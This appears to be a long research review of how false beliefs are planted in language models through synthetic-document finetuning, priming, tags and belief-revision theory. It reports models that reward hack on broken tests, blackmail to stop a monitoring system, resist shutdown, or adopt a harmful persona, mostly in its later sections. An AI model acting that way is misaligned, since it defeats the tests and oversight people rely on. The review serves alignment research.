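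### Belief or pretence?

A model can pass many of these tests by pretending, so passing them does not show that it believes the falsehood. A Llama model told to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content can score 100% on all four kinds of test that Wang and colleagues used. It scores almost as well even when warned that its training included something false.

One reply is that nobody told the SDF models to pretend, and models usually answer a straightforward question with what they take to be true. This is a good defence of the tests for a model in ordinary use, but it is less convincing when researchers use them to improve their methods of planting beliefs. A method could then score well because it implicitly instructs the model to pretend.

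Slocum and colleagues tested this possibility. When they told a model to pretend, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas SDF models mostly kept their claims. This conflicts with the result for honey, perhaps because the instructions and claims differed.

They also created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, which gives a model that is only pretending a reason to stop. The pretending model did give up its subtle and before-cutoff claims much more often than the SDF model. But in a separate trial with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, an SDF model trained on 10,000 documents endorsed drinking bleach less often than a pretending model, which did so about 20% of the time. The SDF model had also done badly on direct questions about bleach, so it had probably never learned the claim properly.

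The harm test makes it less likely that SDF models are only pretending to believe the plausible claims. It does little to settle whether they are pretending to believe the egregious ones, on which they already behave differently from one situation to another.

### One model for any falsehood

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe whatever claim appeared inside a particular tag in its prompt. Their training examples began with a false claim in the tag, followed by a document that took the claim for granted, and covered up to 10,000 such claims. They also included some true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty tag or none, so that it would otherwise behave as before. After training, they put claims in the tag that the model had never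 seen.

A model counted as believing a claim if it acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, believed 9% of the new claims. After training on 100 claims it believed 65%, and each tenfold increase in training claims added about ten percentage points, reaching 86% at 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the trained model more likely to believe them. Belief was lower for false claims from two public collections, one of them RippleEdits, rising from about 16% with 100 training claims to about 60% with 4,000.

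The trained models did more than repeat the claim. One of them, a version of OLMo 2, read in the tag that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale. When asked how the ship's voyage would have differed from an Atlantic crossing, the model said that the ship had been rebuilt in 1920 and that a route from Southampton to Honolulu had opened in 1923. It kept the ship's Atlantic history and invented a later career in the Pacific, which roughly fits the principle of minimal change.

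Other repairs were less successful. A Llama model read that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978, when they founded it in Albuquerque in 1975. When shown a record of the 1975 office in Albuquerque, it described the office as "an early operational location, not the founding site", which didn't explain how the company could have had an office three years before it was founded.

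The false belief is compartmentalised by design, because it is supposed to disappear when the tag does. While the tag is present, the model often behaves as though it has absorbed the claim. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, it used most kinds of claim nearly as often as a model trained with SDF on that claim alone. The exception was claims about events after the cutoff, which had been the easiest to plant with ordinary SDF. A model given one of these in its prompt has no other knowledge of the event and tends to name the prompt as its source.

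The belief was also weaker when challenged. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model kept its claims more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on each claim separately. A larger model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of the time it openly followed its instructions, which is closer to rejecting the claim than to believing it.

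Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a *Jacobian lens*, which converts the activations in a middle layer into the words they push the model towards, including words that never appear in its answer. They measured how strongly the lens picked up words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim. When the model trained with the tag processed one, they were about as rare as when it recalled true facts.

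The trained models also used fewer of these words when the prompt contained false statements outside the tag. Training may therefore have made them somewhat less likely to question their prompts in general, as well as teaching them to rely on the tag.

Finally, Sutradhar and Roger tried to stop the model from citing the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some responses over others. The model earned a reward only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. Its scores rose, and on some tests they matched those of ordinary SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the researchers' measure of belief. A model could earn it by coming to believe the claims or by learning not to say where they came from, and its behavioural scores would rise either way. The lens readings are more informative because they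 were not part of the reward, and they stayed low after the extra training. Even so, they show only that the model was not marking the claim as false, which is also true of a model that has not considered whether the claim is true.

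## Does a planted falsehood disturb beliefs that have nothing to do with it?

Accepting that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not change anyone's mind about the colour of sand. Neither claim bears on the other, and Parikh's axiom requires a rational agent to leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. Language models often break this rule, sometimes after training on a single odd sentence.

### Vermilion sand

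In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained a model on a short text ending with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. The researchers call this *priming*, a term from psychology for the way one experience affects a person's response to the next.

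To study this, the researchers had Google's model Gemini write 1,320 short texts, which they named Outlandish. Each text ends in one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through dull and fantastical stories to falsehoods and scrambled words. One of the falsehoods is that a compass measures the temperature of a geyser and that its needle points towards the nearest haggis.

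Each experiment used one text. The researchers slipped it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of examples while the model was training on something else. They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt).

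A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when the word remains very unlikely. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still hardly ever write it. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled the model's answers and found that the keyword appeared more often as the score rose.

They tested eight measurements, including the text's length and how hard it was to read, to see which could predict priming before any training. The best predictor was how probable the model found the keyword, given the words that led up to it. Texts primed the model if this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and hardly primed it if the probability was higher. The pattern held for three families of models, and appeared after a model had seen the text only three times. Rare words have more room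 to rise in probability, but that does not fully explain the pattern, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts.

So the predictor is how surprising the text is, regardless of whether it is true. A true sentence with an unexpected last word should disturb the model about as much as a false one. But a text about a colour had much less priming effect on prompts about countries or jobs, and surprise was a much weaker predictor when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

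Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, Gemini rewrites the text to spread the surprise over several words. For example, a text that says ripe bananas are vermilion might call them bright red-orange before naming the colour. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, which still learned the original claim. Adding texts that spelled out the claim's consequences helped less, so priming is probably not just a failure to work out what follows from the claim.

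The second remedy, *ignore-topk*, discards the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights. In PaLM 2 it cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Nobody knows why this works. Priming rose with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in the other two models, so one natural explanation of priming, that surprising texts take more learning, fits the results only in PaLM 2.

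### When Harry Potter becomes real

Priming makes a model overuse a word, but synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can disturb its broader judgment about which things exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this *reality drift* in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. In their main experiments, the documents described the habits, including self-promotion, of PRISM-4, an AI model from an invented company called Nexus Research.

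To measure belief, the researchers gave the trained model questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They averaged the results over seven phrasings and several system prompts. Their list had 50 real things (such as penicillin), 49 well-known fictional ones (such as the Death Star), and 47 that they had made up (such as Orrenhaus Labs). The *separation* is the average belief in the real things minus the average belief in the fictional or made-up ones. A model that told them apart perfectly would score 100 points.

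Nutter and colleagues also tried a different way of training on the same documents, which they call *grafting*. A chat model starts as a *base model*, which only predicts text, and *post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Ordinary SDF trains the finished assistant on the documents. Grafting instead trains the base model on them and adds the resulting change in its weights to the assistant's weights. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. "Decisiveness" measures how consistent the model's preferences are.

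| | Before | Ordinary SDF | Transferred update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents about PRISM-4** | | | |
| Belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Separation, real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Separation, real and fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| **Documents about false facts** | | | |
| Belief in the false facts | 9.8 | 92.8 | 81.8 |
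| Separation, real and made-up | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |

After ordinary SDF, the probability the model gave to the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55%. With the transferred update, the probabilities were 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter.

The figures for famous fiction are probably too high. In four of the seven phrasings, the two permitted answers typically had less than 5% of the probability combined, so the comparison was between words the model would seldom have written. When the models could answer freely, belief in known fiction after ordinary SDF was about 30% instead of 53%, while belief in made-up things hardly changed, at 58% instead of 60%. The separation measured by a linear probe also shrank, from 30 points to 10, but mainly because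 real things scored as less real.

Drift was much milder in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, where the separation between real and made-up things fell from 84 to 77. However, belief in the planted entities reached only 73%, and the researchers had not tuned the training for a model of that size.

### Preferences that stop being consistent

To measure decisiveness, Nutter and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, and estimated the probability P(x ≻ y) that it prefers x to y. Decisiveness is the average of

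|2P(x ≻ y) − 1|.

The score is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 (100 on the table's scale) if the model always makes the same choice. Ordinary SDF roughly halved the score. Training can legitimately give a model new preferences, but here the model's preferences became weaker overall.

Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had already used this measure in *your model organisms might be fried*, and found that most models trained to have some unusual trait had lost decisiveness. Some of those models were trained on harmful advice instead of documents about an invented world, so the loss is not unique to planted falsehoods.

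They also found that invented names appeared in ordinary answers. Of 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on the PRISM-4 documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% answered prompts unrelated to AI or technology. One commenter thought the decisiveness results might reflect a real effect but found the other evidence of damage weak, since models built to have a quirk will naturally show it.

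### False facts about real things

Documents about PRISM-4 may be unusually likely to cause reality drift, because they teach the model that an unfamiliar company exists. Nutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with five false claims, most of them about familiar things. Two of the claims were that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on the programming language Python.

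The separation between real and made-up things fell by 20 points, compared with 56 for the PRISM-4 documents. The content may explain the smaller drop, but so may the training mixture, half of which was now ordinary text and conversations. But decisiveness fell as far as before, and the score on a test of graduate-level science dropped from 62% to 30%. The science score was 58% with the transferred update.

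The transferred update had planted the claims less firmly, which might have made it seem less disruptive than it was. The researchers therefore compared it with an earlier stage of ordinary SDF, when belief in the claims was 84%, close to the transferred update's 82%. The separation at that stage was 60 points, lower than the 67 at the end of training. Most of the drift had come early, and the model partly recovered while its belief in the claims was still growing, so more belief in a falsehood does not have to mean more drift.

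### Old names for birds

Training can change a model broadly even when it contains no falsehood in the usual sense. Jan Betley and co-authors finetuned a model to give outdated names for bird species (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026). The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century on other subjects, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

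In another experiment, they trained the model on 90 harmless details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identifies him, but because they all fit him, the model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

One explanation is that the model infers who is speaking. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security wrote that the model learned from many texts by nineteenth-century speakers, and from none by people who talk like the nineteenth century only when naming birds. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a nineteenth-century speaker and 1 in 1,000,000 to a modern speaker with this habit. Both would use the old names, so the model should still assign the nineteenth-century speaker 1,000 times the probability of the modern one.

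Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list ordinary learning from the data and the geometry of the model's internal representations as alternatives to the idea that the model selects a persona. Each theory should predict which data has side effects, but researchers had only dozens of examples to test them on. Ye and colleagues therefore built an automatic search, which found 6,575 small training sets that read much like ordinary material but produce one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who tried to predict the behaviour from the data were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the search looked for surprising cases, these figures do not measure how common such effects are, but they do suggest that reading the training data gives little warning of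 them.

### Mistake or sensible inference?

Mentioning the telegraph is a good prediction if the bird model's task is to continue a text in keeping with its speaker, but it is a wrong answer when someone today asks about recent inventions. The model's inference about the speaker is sound, but the model applies it to a conversation in which the speaker is supposed to be a present-day assistant. This case fits well with Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a model may be closer to a simulator of agents than to an agent. On that view, the training has changed which speaker the model simulates, and its information about the telegraph may be intact.

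The same defence covers part of reality drift. Someone who reads thousands of matter-of-fact documents about an unfamiliar company might reasonably become more willing to believe that other unfamiliar companies exist, including Orrenhaus Labs. The defence does not cover believing that Harry Potter is real, because the model had plenty of evidence that he is fictional, and documents about PRISM-4 do not weaken that evidence. A model could still infer, as a reader of a novel does, that it is now reading the kind of text in which invented things are real, but it would be wrong to apply that assumption when asked plainly what exists.

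Calling sand vermilion is harder to justify, because a claim about joy is not evidence about sand, and I know of no kind of speaker who calls everything vermilion.

 

### The falsehood or the way of planting it?

A planted falsehood is not isolated if the system also comes to believe that Harry Potter is real. But if the planting method causes this damage, a better method might leave the falsehood isolated.

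Most of the reality drift does seem to come from the method. Ordinary SDF and the transferred update used the same PRISM-4 documents and produced about equally strong belief in them, but the transferred update caused only about a third as much drift. The comparison is less clear in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model, where the transferred update caused almost no drift but belief in the planted entities reached only 48%, compared with 93% for ordinary SDF.

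Nutter and colleagues also trained the Qwen3-14B base model on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then post-trained it themselves. This model believed in the planted entities as firmly as the others, at about 95%. Its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a control model trained on ordinary text instead of the documents. A model can therefore hold the same falsehood with almost no reality drift if post-training comes afterwards. The researchers think ordinary SDF interferes with what post-training taught the model, although their own post-training was far shorter than a commercial developer's.

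Results with tags support the same conclusion. When the researchers began each document with a short tag, as Slocum and colleagues had done, belief in made-up things after ordinary SDF was 28%, compared with 59% without the tag and about 6% before any training. A tag provides another explanation for strange text, which is that it belongs with the tag. The tags also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to instil, by about 13 points out of 100.

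Sutradhar and Roger found something similar with their model that takes its false claims from a tag in the prompt. Although it had trained on roughly a thousand false claims, it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained with ordinary SDF on a single claim lost much of that ability. The number of falsehoods apparently matters less than whether the model can tie them to a particular context, though ordinary conversations in the training mixture may also have helped.

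However, new content can itself do harm. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on a held-back set of facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it had not known. Accuracy stayed steady when the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew. Finetuning alone therefore did not cause the loss, but the result does not show that new facts must be false to cause it.

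The clearest test of whether falsity itself matters compares false facts with matched true ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true account. For each event, they trained one copy of the model on answers giving the true outcome and another on answers giving a false one. They then asked unrelated questions and counted *misaligned* answers, such as ones that express harmful aims. Models trained on the true versions gave misaligned answers at the usual rate, while those trained on the false versions gave more.

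The more the model still believed the truth after training, the more misaligned it was. A linear probe measured this belief by how much more true the real outcome looked than the false one. Across the 12 facts, this margin correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. A claim about Pluto was an exception, causing more misalignment than its margin predicted. The overall pattern may arise because the model again infers something about the speaker, in this case that they are a liar because they keep asserting what they know to be false. In related experiments with wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, internal measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming rose the most.

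Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also planted each false outcome in two ways. They produced one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They produced the other by describing to the model a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the answers from the described world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and usually left the model believing the falsehood.

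A falsehood that the model asserts without believing can therefore disturb its unrelated behaviour more than one it has come to believe. Belief explains only part of this, because the models trained on a story tended to be less misaligned even when they retained the truth as well as the others did. The two sets of answers also differed enough in wording for a simple classifier to tell them apart by that alone.

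## Does a planted falsehood last when later evidence or training goes against it?

After a system accepts that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it may learn things that count against the claim. Whether the false belief survives depends on how the system re-ranked its possible worlds when it accepted the claim, and AGM theory places almost no constraints on that re-ranking.

### Rules for the next revision

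*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) added four postulates to the AGM ones, each about an agent that learns one thing and then another.

| Postulate | Example |
|---|---|
| If the second statement entails the first, the first makes no difference to what the agent ends up believing | "It is in Italy", then "It is in Rome", has the same effect as "It is in Rome" |
| If the second contradicts the first, the first makes no difference | "It is in Rome", then "It is not in Rome", has the same effect as "It is not in Rome" |
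| If the second alone would make the agent believe the first, the agent believes the first after learning both | A trusted guidebook that puts the tower in Rome cannot undo an earlier announcement that it is there |
| If the second alone would not make the agent reject the first, the agent does not reject it after learning both | A guidebook that leaves the location open cannot undo the announcement either |

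Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, describe this in terms of possible worlds ranked by plausibility. When the system accepts that the tower is in Rome, the Rome worlds keep their order relative to one another, and so do the Paris worlds. No Rome world becomes less plausible relative to a Paris world.

In the guidebook example, the system started with four worlds, from most to least plausible: A (tower and guidebook both say Paris), B (both say Rome), C (tower in Paris, guidebook says Rome) and D (tower in Rome, guidebook says Paris). Accepting the falsehood that the tower is in Rome puts B first. A must stay ahead of C, but D can rank anywhere below B. If the system then reads "Paris" in the guidebook, it rules out B and C, and the falsehood survives only if D ranks ahead of A.

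A flat denial is simpler. Under the second postulate, a system that accepts "The tower is in Rome" and then "The tower is not in Rome" ends up with the beliefs it would have had if nobody had planted the falsehood. But the postulate can remove too much. Suppose the system accepts the single sentence "The tower and the Louvre are both in Rome" and then learns that the tower is not. It goes back to believing that the Louvre is in Paris, although the denial concerned only the tower. The system would also lose a truth that it had accepted in the same sentence as a falsehood, once the falsehood was denied.

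### Should the latest information win?

In *Sequences of Revisions*, Boutilier (1992) called the conservative policy *natural revision*. It moves only the most plausible Rome worlds to the front, so the guidebook removes the falsehood. The moderate policy is Nayak's *lexicographic revision*. It moves all the Rome worlds forward, which leads the system to conclude that the guidebook is wrong. Booth and Meyer point out that these are the most and least conservative rules that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow.

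Under natural revision, even unrelated news can undo the falsehood, just as it undid the belief that Fred was red. Suppose the system also believes that a certain bakery is open. It would be equally surprised to find the tower in Rome or the bakery closed, and it sees no connection between the two. It accepts that the tower is in Rome, then learns that the bakery has closed. When it accepted the falsehood, natural revision made only the world with the tower in Rome and the bakery open more plausible. The most plausible world with a closed bakery therefore still has the tower in Paris, so the system returns to believing that the tower is there.

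The result also depends far too much on the order of events. If the system reads "Paris" in the guidebook before it accepts the falsehood, natural revision changes nothing, because the system already believed that the guidebook said Paris. When it then accepts that the tower is in Rome, it moves to B and concludes that the guidebook says Rome, despite having just read the page.

Lexicographic revision has the opposite fault. No number of guidebooks can remove the falsehood, because a world in which they are all wrong still ranks ahead of every Paris world. Booth and Meyer give an example of the harm this can do. A visitor to a wildlife park sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor concludes that it was never red, because the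 local's remark came after the first sighting.

They propose *restrained revision*, which keeps the old order except that it moves the most plausible Rome worlds to the front and breaks ties in favour of Rome. The visitor then still believes that the creature is red. But the falsehood about the tower disappears as quickly as it does under natural revision, in both the guidebook and bakery cases, because neither involves a tie. Restrained revision also conflicts with Darwiche and Pearl's view of another case. Someone believes that either John or Mary committed a murder, but not both, then gets persuasive evidence against John, followed by persuasive evidence against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think this person should conclude that both did it, but under restrained revision the person concludes that only Mary did.

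Natural revision is the rule that makes falsehoods easiest to remove, but it also makes true beliefs easy to lose. Aravanis reports results by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showing that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can eventually reach the truth wherever any method could, while natural revision sometimes fails. These results assume that agents receive only true information, so they don't cover planted falsehoods.

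### How firmly was the falsehood planted?

Spohn had already rejected both orderings in *Ordinal Conditional Functions*. He thought that one accepts new information as firmly as possible and the other as weakly as possible, and that neither is right in every case. He also wanted an agent to be able to undo a change completely, which lexicographic revision does not allow. Under it, a system that accepts "Rome" and then "Paris" moves from A, B, C, D to B, D, A, C and then to A, C, B, D. It has its old beliefs back, but C is now ahead of B, so it is less willing to trust the guidebook. If it later reads "Rome" there, it will assume a misprint, whereas before anyone planted the falsehood it would have believed the book.

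His solution was the system of numerical ranks and firmness, n, already applied to the guidebook. The general rule is as follows. Write κ(w) for the rank of a world w, and κ(p) for the rank of the most plausible world in which p is true. After the system accepts p with firmness n, the new ranks are

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p) if p is true in w,

κ′(w) = n + κ(w) − κ(¬p) if p is false in w.

Under this rule, the falsehood survives the guidebook only if n is greater than 2. If n is 2, A and D tie, and the system suspends judgment about where the tower is. The system can undo the planting by accepting "Paris" with firmness 1, which restores all four original ranks.

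Evidence also adds up under this rule. Suppose several guidebooks are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. Each one that puts the tower in Paris counts 2 against Rome, so a falsehood planted with firmness n survives k of them only if n is greater than 2k. With firmness 5, it survives two guidebooks but not three.

| What the system learns after accepting "Rome" | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision | Ranks, with firmness 5 |
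|---|---|---|---|
| One guidebook says Paris | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| Ten independent guidebooks say Paris | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| An unconnected bakery has closed | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| The tower is not in Rome | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The column for numerical ranks is the most sensible. The ranks treat the two subjects as independent, so under Spohn's rule the bakery's closure does not affect the belief about the tower, however small n is. But the rule cannot always protect unrelated beliefs in the way Parikh wanted. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) reports that it is inconsistent with Parikh's axiom.

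The theory also leaves open where n comes from. Spohn thought that rules of rationality govern how an agent adjusts its other beliefs to an initial change, but not how that change arises. Whoever plants a falsehood can therefore choose its firmness, and the firmer it is, the more contrary evidence a perfectly rational system will need to give it up.

### Fabricated facts under further training

Aravanis shows that one can describe the training of small neural networks with binary inputs and outputs as a series of lexicographic revisions. Language models are very different from these networks, and nobody assigns degrees of firmness to their beliefs. So researchers have to plant a falsehood, continue training the model and see how much of it remains.

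Before the experiments on vermilion sand, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) used a smaller version of the same collection of texts to test whether a planted falsehood lasts through later training. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, they wrote five absurd claims, each two sentences long. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. They had another model rephrase each claim in at least 200 ways, then inserted these versions into the training of PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, while it was learning to follow ordinary instructions. They then continued the ordinary training without the claim and checked whether the model still predicted the claim's unusual keywords, such as "Uranus" and "toilet".

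After 200 insertions, the model still recalled keywords 10,000 training steps later. With fewer insertions, it forgot quickly at first, but this levelled off, and even after only 10 insertions it retained some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. One insertion every 1,200 steps was enough to maintain perfect recall. Persistence was similar in models with between 128 million and 24 billion parameters.

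They also compared each absurd claim with sensible sentences that used the same keywords and with a scrambled version of the claim. The model forgot both much faster than the absurd claim. This is the reverse of what we would expect from an entrenchment ordering, since the claims that conflicted most with what the model had already learned lasted longest. It also seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible claims are harder to plant.

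The difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a claim and defended it, while Sun and colleagues tested whether it could complete a sentence it had seen in training. A person can remember for years that someone once said mammals came from Uranus, because it is absurd, without believing it. In most of the experiments, each training batch also contained only two texts, so an inserted claim made up half of its batch, far more than a stray falsehood would in commercial training.

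The later training did not really go against the claims, either. Sun and colleagues compared the changes that the absurd claims made to the model's weights with the changes made by the ordinary training. The cosine similarity between them was about 0.003, so they were almost at right angles. For two successive blocks of training on the same claim, it was 0.88. Instruction-following examples don't cover where mammals came from, and training on them barely changed the weights that stored the claim. Like a cyclist's false belief about steering, the falsehoods lasted because nothing required the model to revise them.

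Another method removed them easily. Every 500 steps, the researchers undid the smallest 85% of the changes to the weights. The model still learned its main task almost as well, but its recall of the absurd claim fell nearly to zero. This worked whether the claim appeared once every 800 steps or once every 25. In the vermilion study, the researchers instead discarded the largest changes, which stopped the claim from spreading to other subjects but left the memory in place.

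### When someone withdraws the support

A system can also lose a reason for a belief without gaining a reason for the opposite. Suppose it believes that the tower is in Rome because of a letter, and the letter turns out to be forged. Whether it should drop the belief depends on what other reasons it has. A belief base handles this correctly because the agent derives its other beliefs from whatever remains in the base.

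Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether language models do the same. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer, but now because it has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

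They gave this task and three existing reasoning tests to ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a brief explanation before it answered the second time.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
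|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority or score | 100 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| Keeping track of events (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

On the first two tasks, the models seem to treat the withdrawal of a reason as a rejection of the conclusion it supported. They look very good at revising when the answer should change, but much of that success may come from a general tendency to abandon their first answer. The pattern is weaker on ProofWriter because the models did badly on it throughout. On bAbI, they did slightly worse when the answer should change. Individual models also differed widely. In a later set of runs, Llama 3.1 kept the right answer in 91% of the priority cases and Qwen3-14B in only 17%.

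In some of the written explanations, a model left out the candidate whose priority the researchers had withdrawn and compared only the other two. It seems to have taken "we no longer say that B has priority" to mean that B was disqualified, which in AGM terms confuses contraction with accepting a negation.

Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Training them on examples helped more, adding 32 to 53 points depending on the task, but training on the priority task raised accuracy on the others by only 2 to 6 points. The models may have learned the pattern of each task without learning to reassess evidence in general.

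If models handle planted claims in the same way, a falsehood that rests on statements in the prompt should be easy to correct, even when the user withdraws only one of several reasons for it. The same habit could also make a model give up true conclusions along with the falsehood, even though it had other grounds for them. Park and colleagues did not test beliefs trained into a model's weights. Such beliefs don't rest on a single statement that a user could withdraw, and models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the documents' claims even when told that their training had included something false.

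### A belief that later training ignored

Jose and Stastny tested a planted belief differently, by checking whether it changed what a model learned from later training. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become *misaligned* much more broadly, for example by deceiving users or resisting oversight. Researchers can often prevent this broader misalignment by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case, although the model still learns to reward hack. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

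A model that already believed reward hacking was acceptable should not need the prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a valuable way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones.

The belief took hold by the usual tests. The model endorsed it when asked directly, relied on it in related tasks and defended it in debate more often than the original model did. It also judged examples of reward hacking from the later training more favourably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

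Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made wrong on purpose. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code. They did the same with a copy of Llama that had not seen the documents. In both groups, the models they compared ended up cheating almost every time.

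They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two measured how often the model tried blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct.

The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in the group with the documents only 1 time in 126. Inoculation prompts of a sentence or two kept the original model's score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The planted belief failed to do this, and the model became more misaligned than if the researchers had planted nothing.

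Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of blackmail from about 0% to about 90%, and the researchers are not sure why. Critics have called this kind of blackmail scenario unrealistic, but the effect remains when it is left out.

| Misalignment without the blackmail test | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
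|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Cheating accounts for most of the larger increase, but some of it may come from reinforcement learning in general, since the model with the documents also rose to 0.334 when the researchers trained it on problems it could not cheat on.

In this report's terms, the belief was compartmentalised. It affected what the model said about reward hacking but not how the model changed when it learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. A document explaining why reward hacking is not a sign of misalignment has to mention both, and the model may have learned the association more thoroughly than the argument.

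They also ran a positive control to test whether planted documents could steer later learning. About 19,000 documents claimed that models that exploit loopholes tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Llama did not already strongly associate the two, and learning to cheat did not by itself change how it reasoned about ethics. It gave consequentialist reasons much more often after training on the documents and then learning to cheat, but not after training on the documents alone.

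Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but, at the scale they tested, cannot override an old one. Slocum and colleagues' results fit this, since the planted claims that most closely resembled knowledge inside the model concerned events it had read nothing about. But only a few claims passed the test for that resemblance, and the test measured something quite different from what Jose and Stastny measured.

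The two experiments are also less comparable than they seem, because one set of documents had to make a trait appear and the other had to stop one from appearing, which may be harder. The researchers acknowledge that the first set also tried to add an association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. They used a single model and a single kind of task, and a model's original training may tie reward hacking unusually closely to other bad behaviour. Two hundred million tokens is also very small compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in that original training, so a much larger set of documents might still override the old association.

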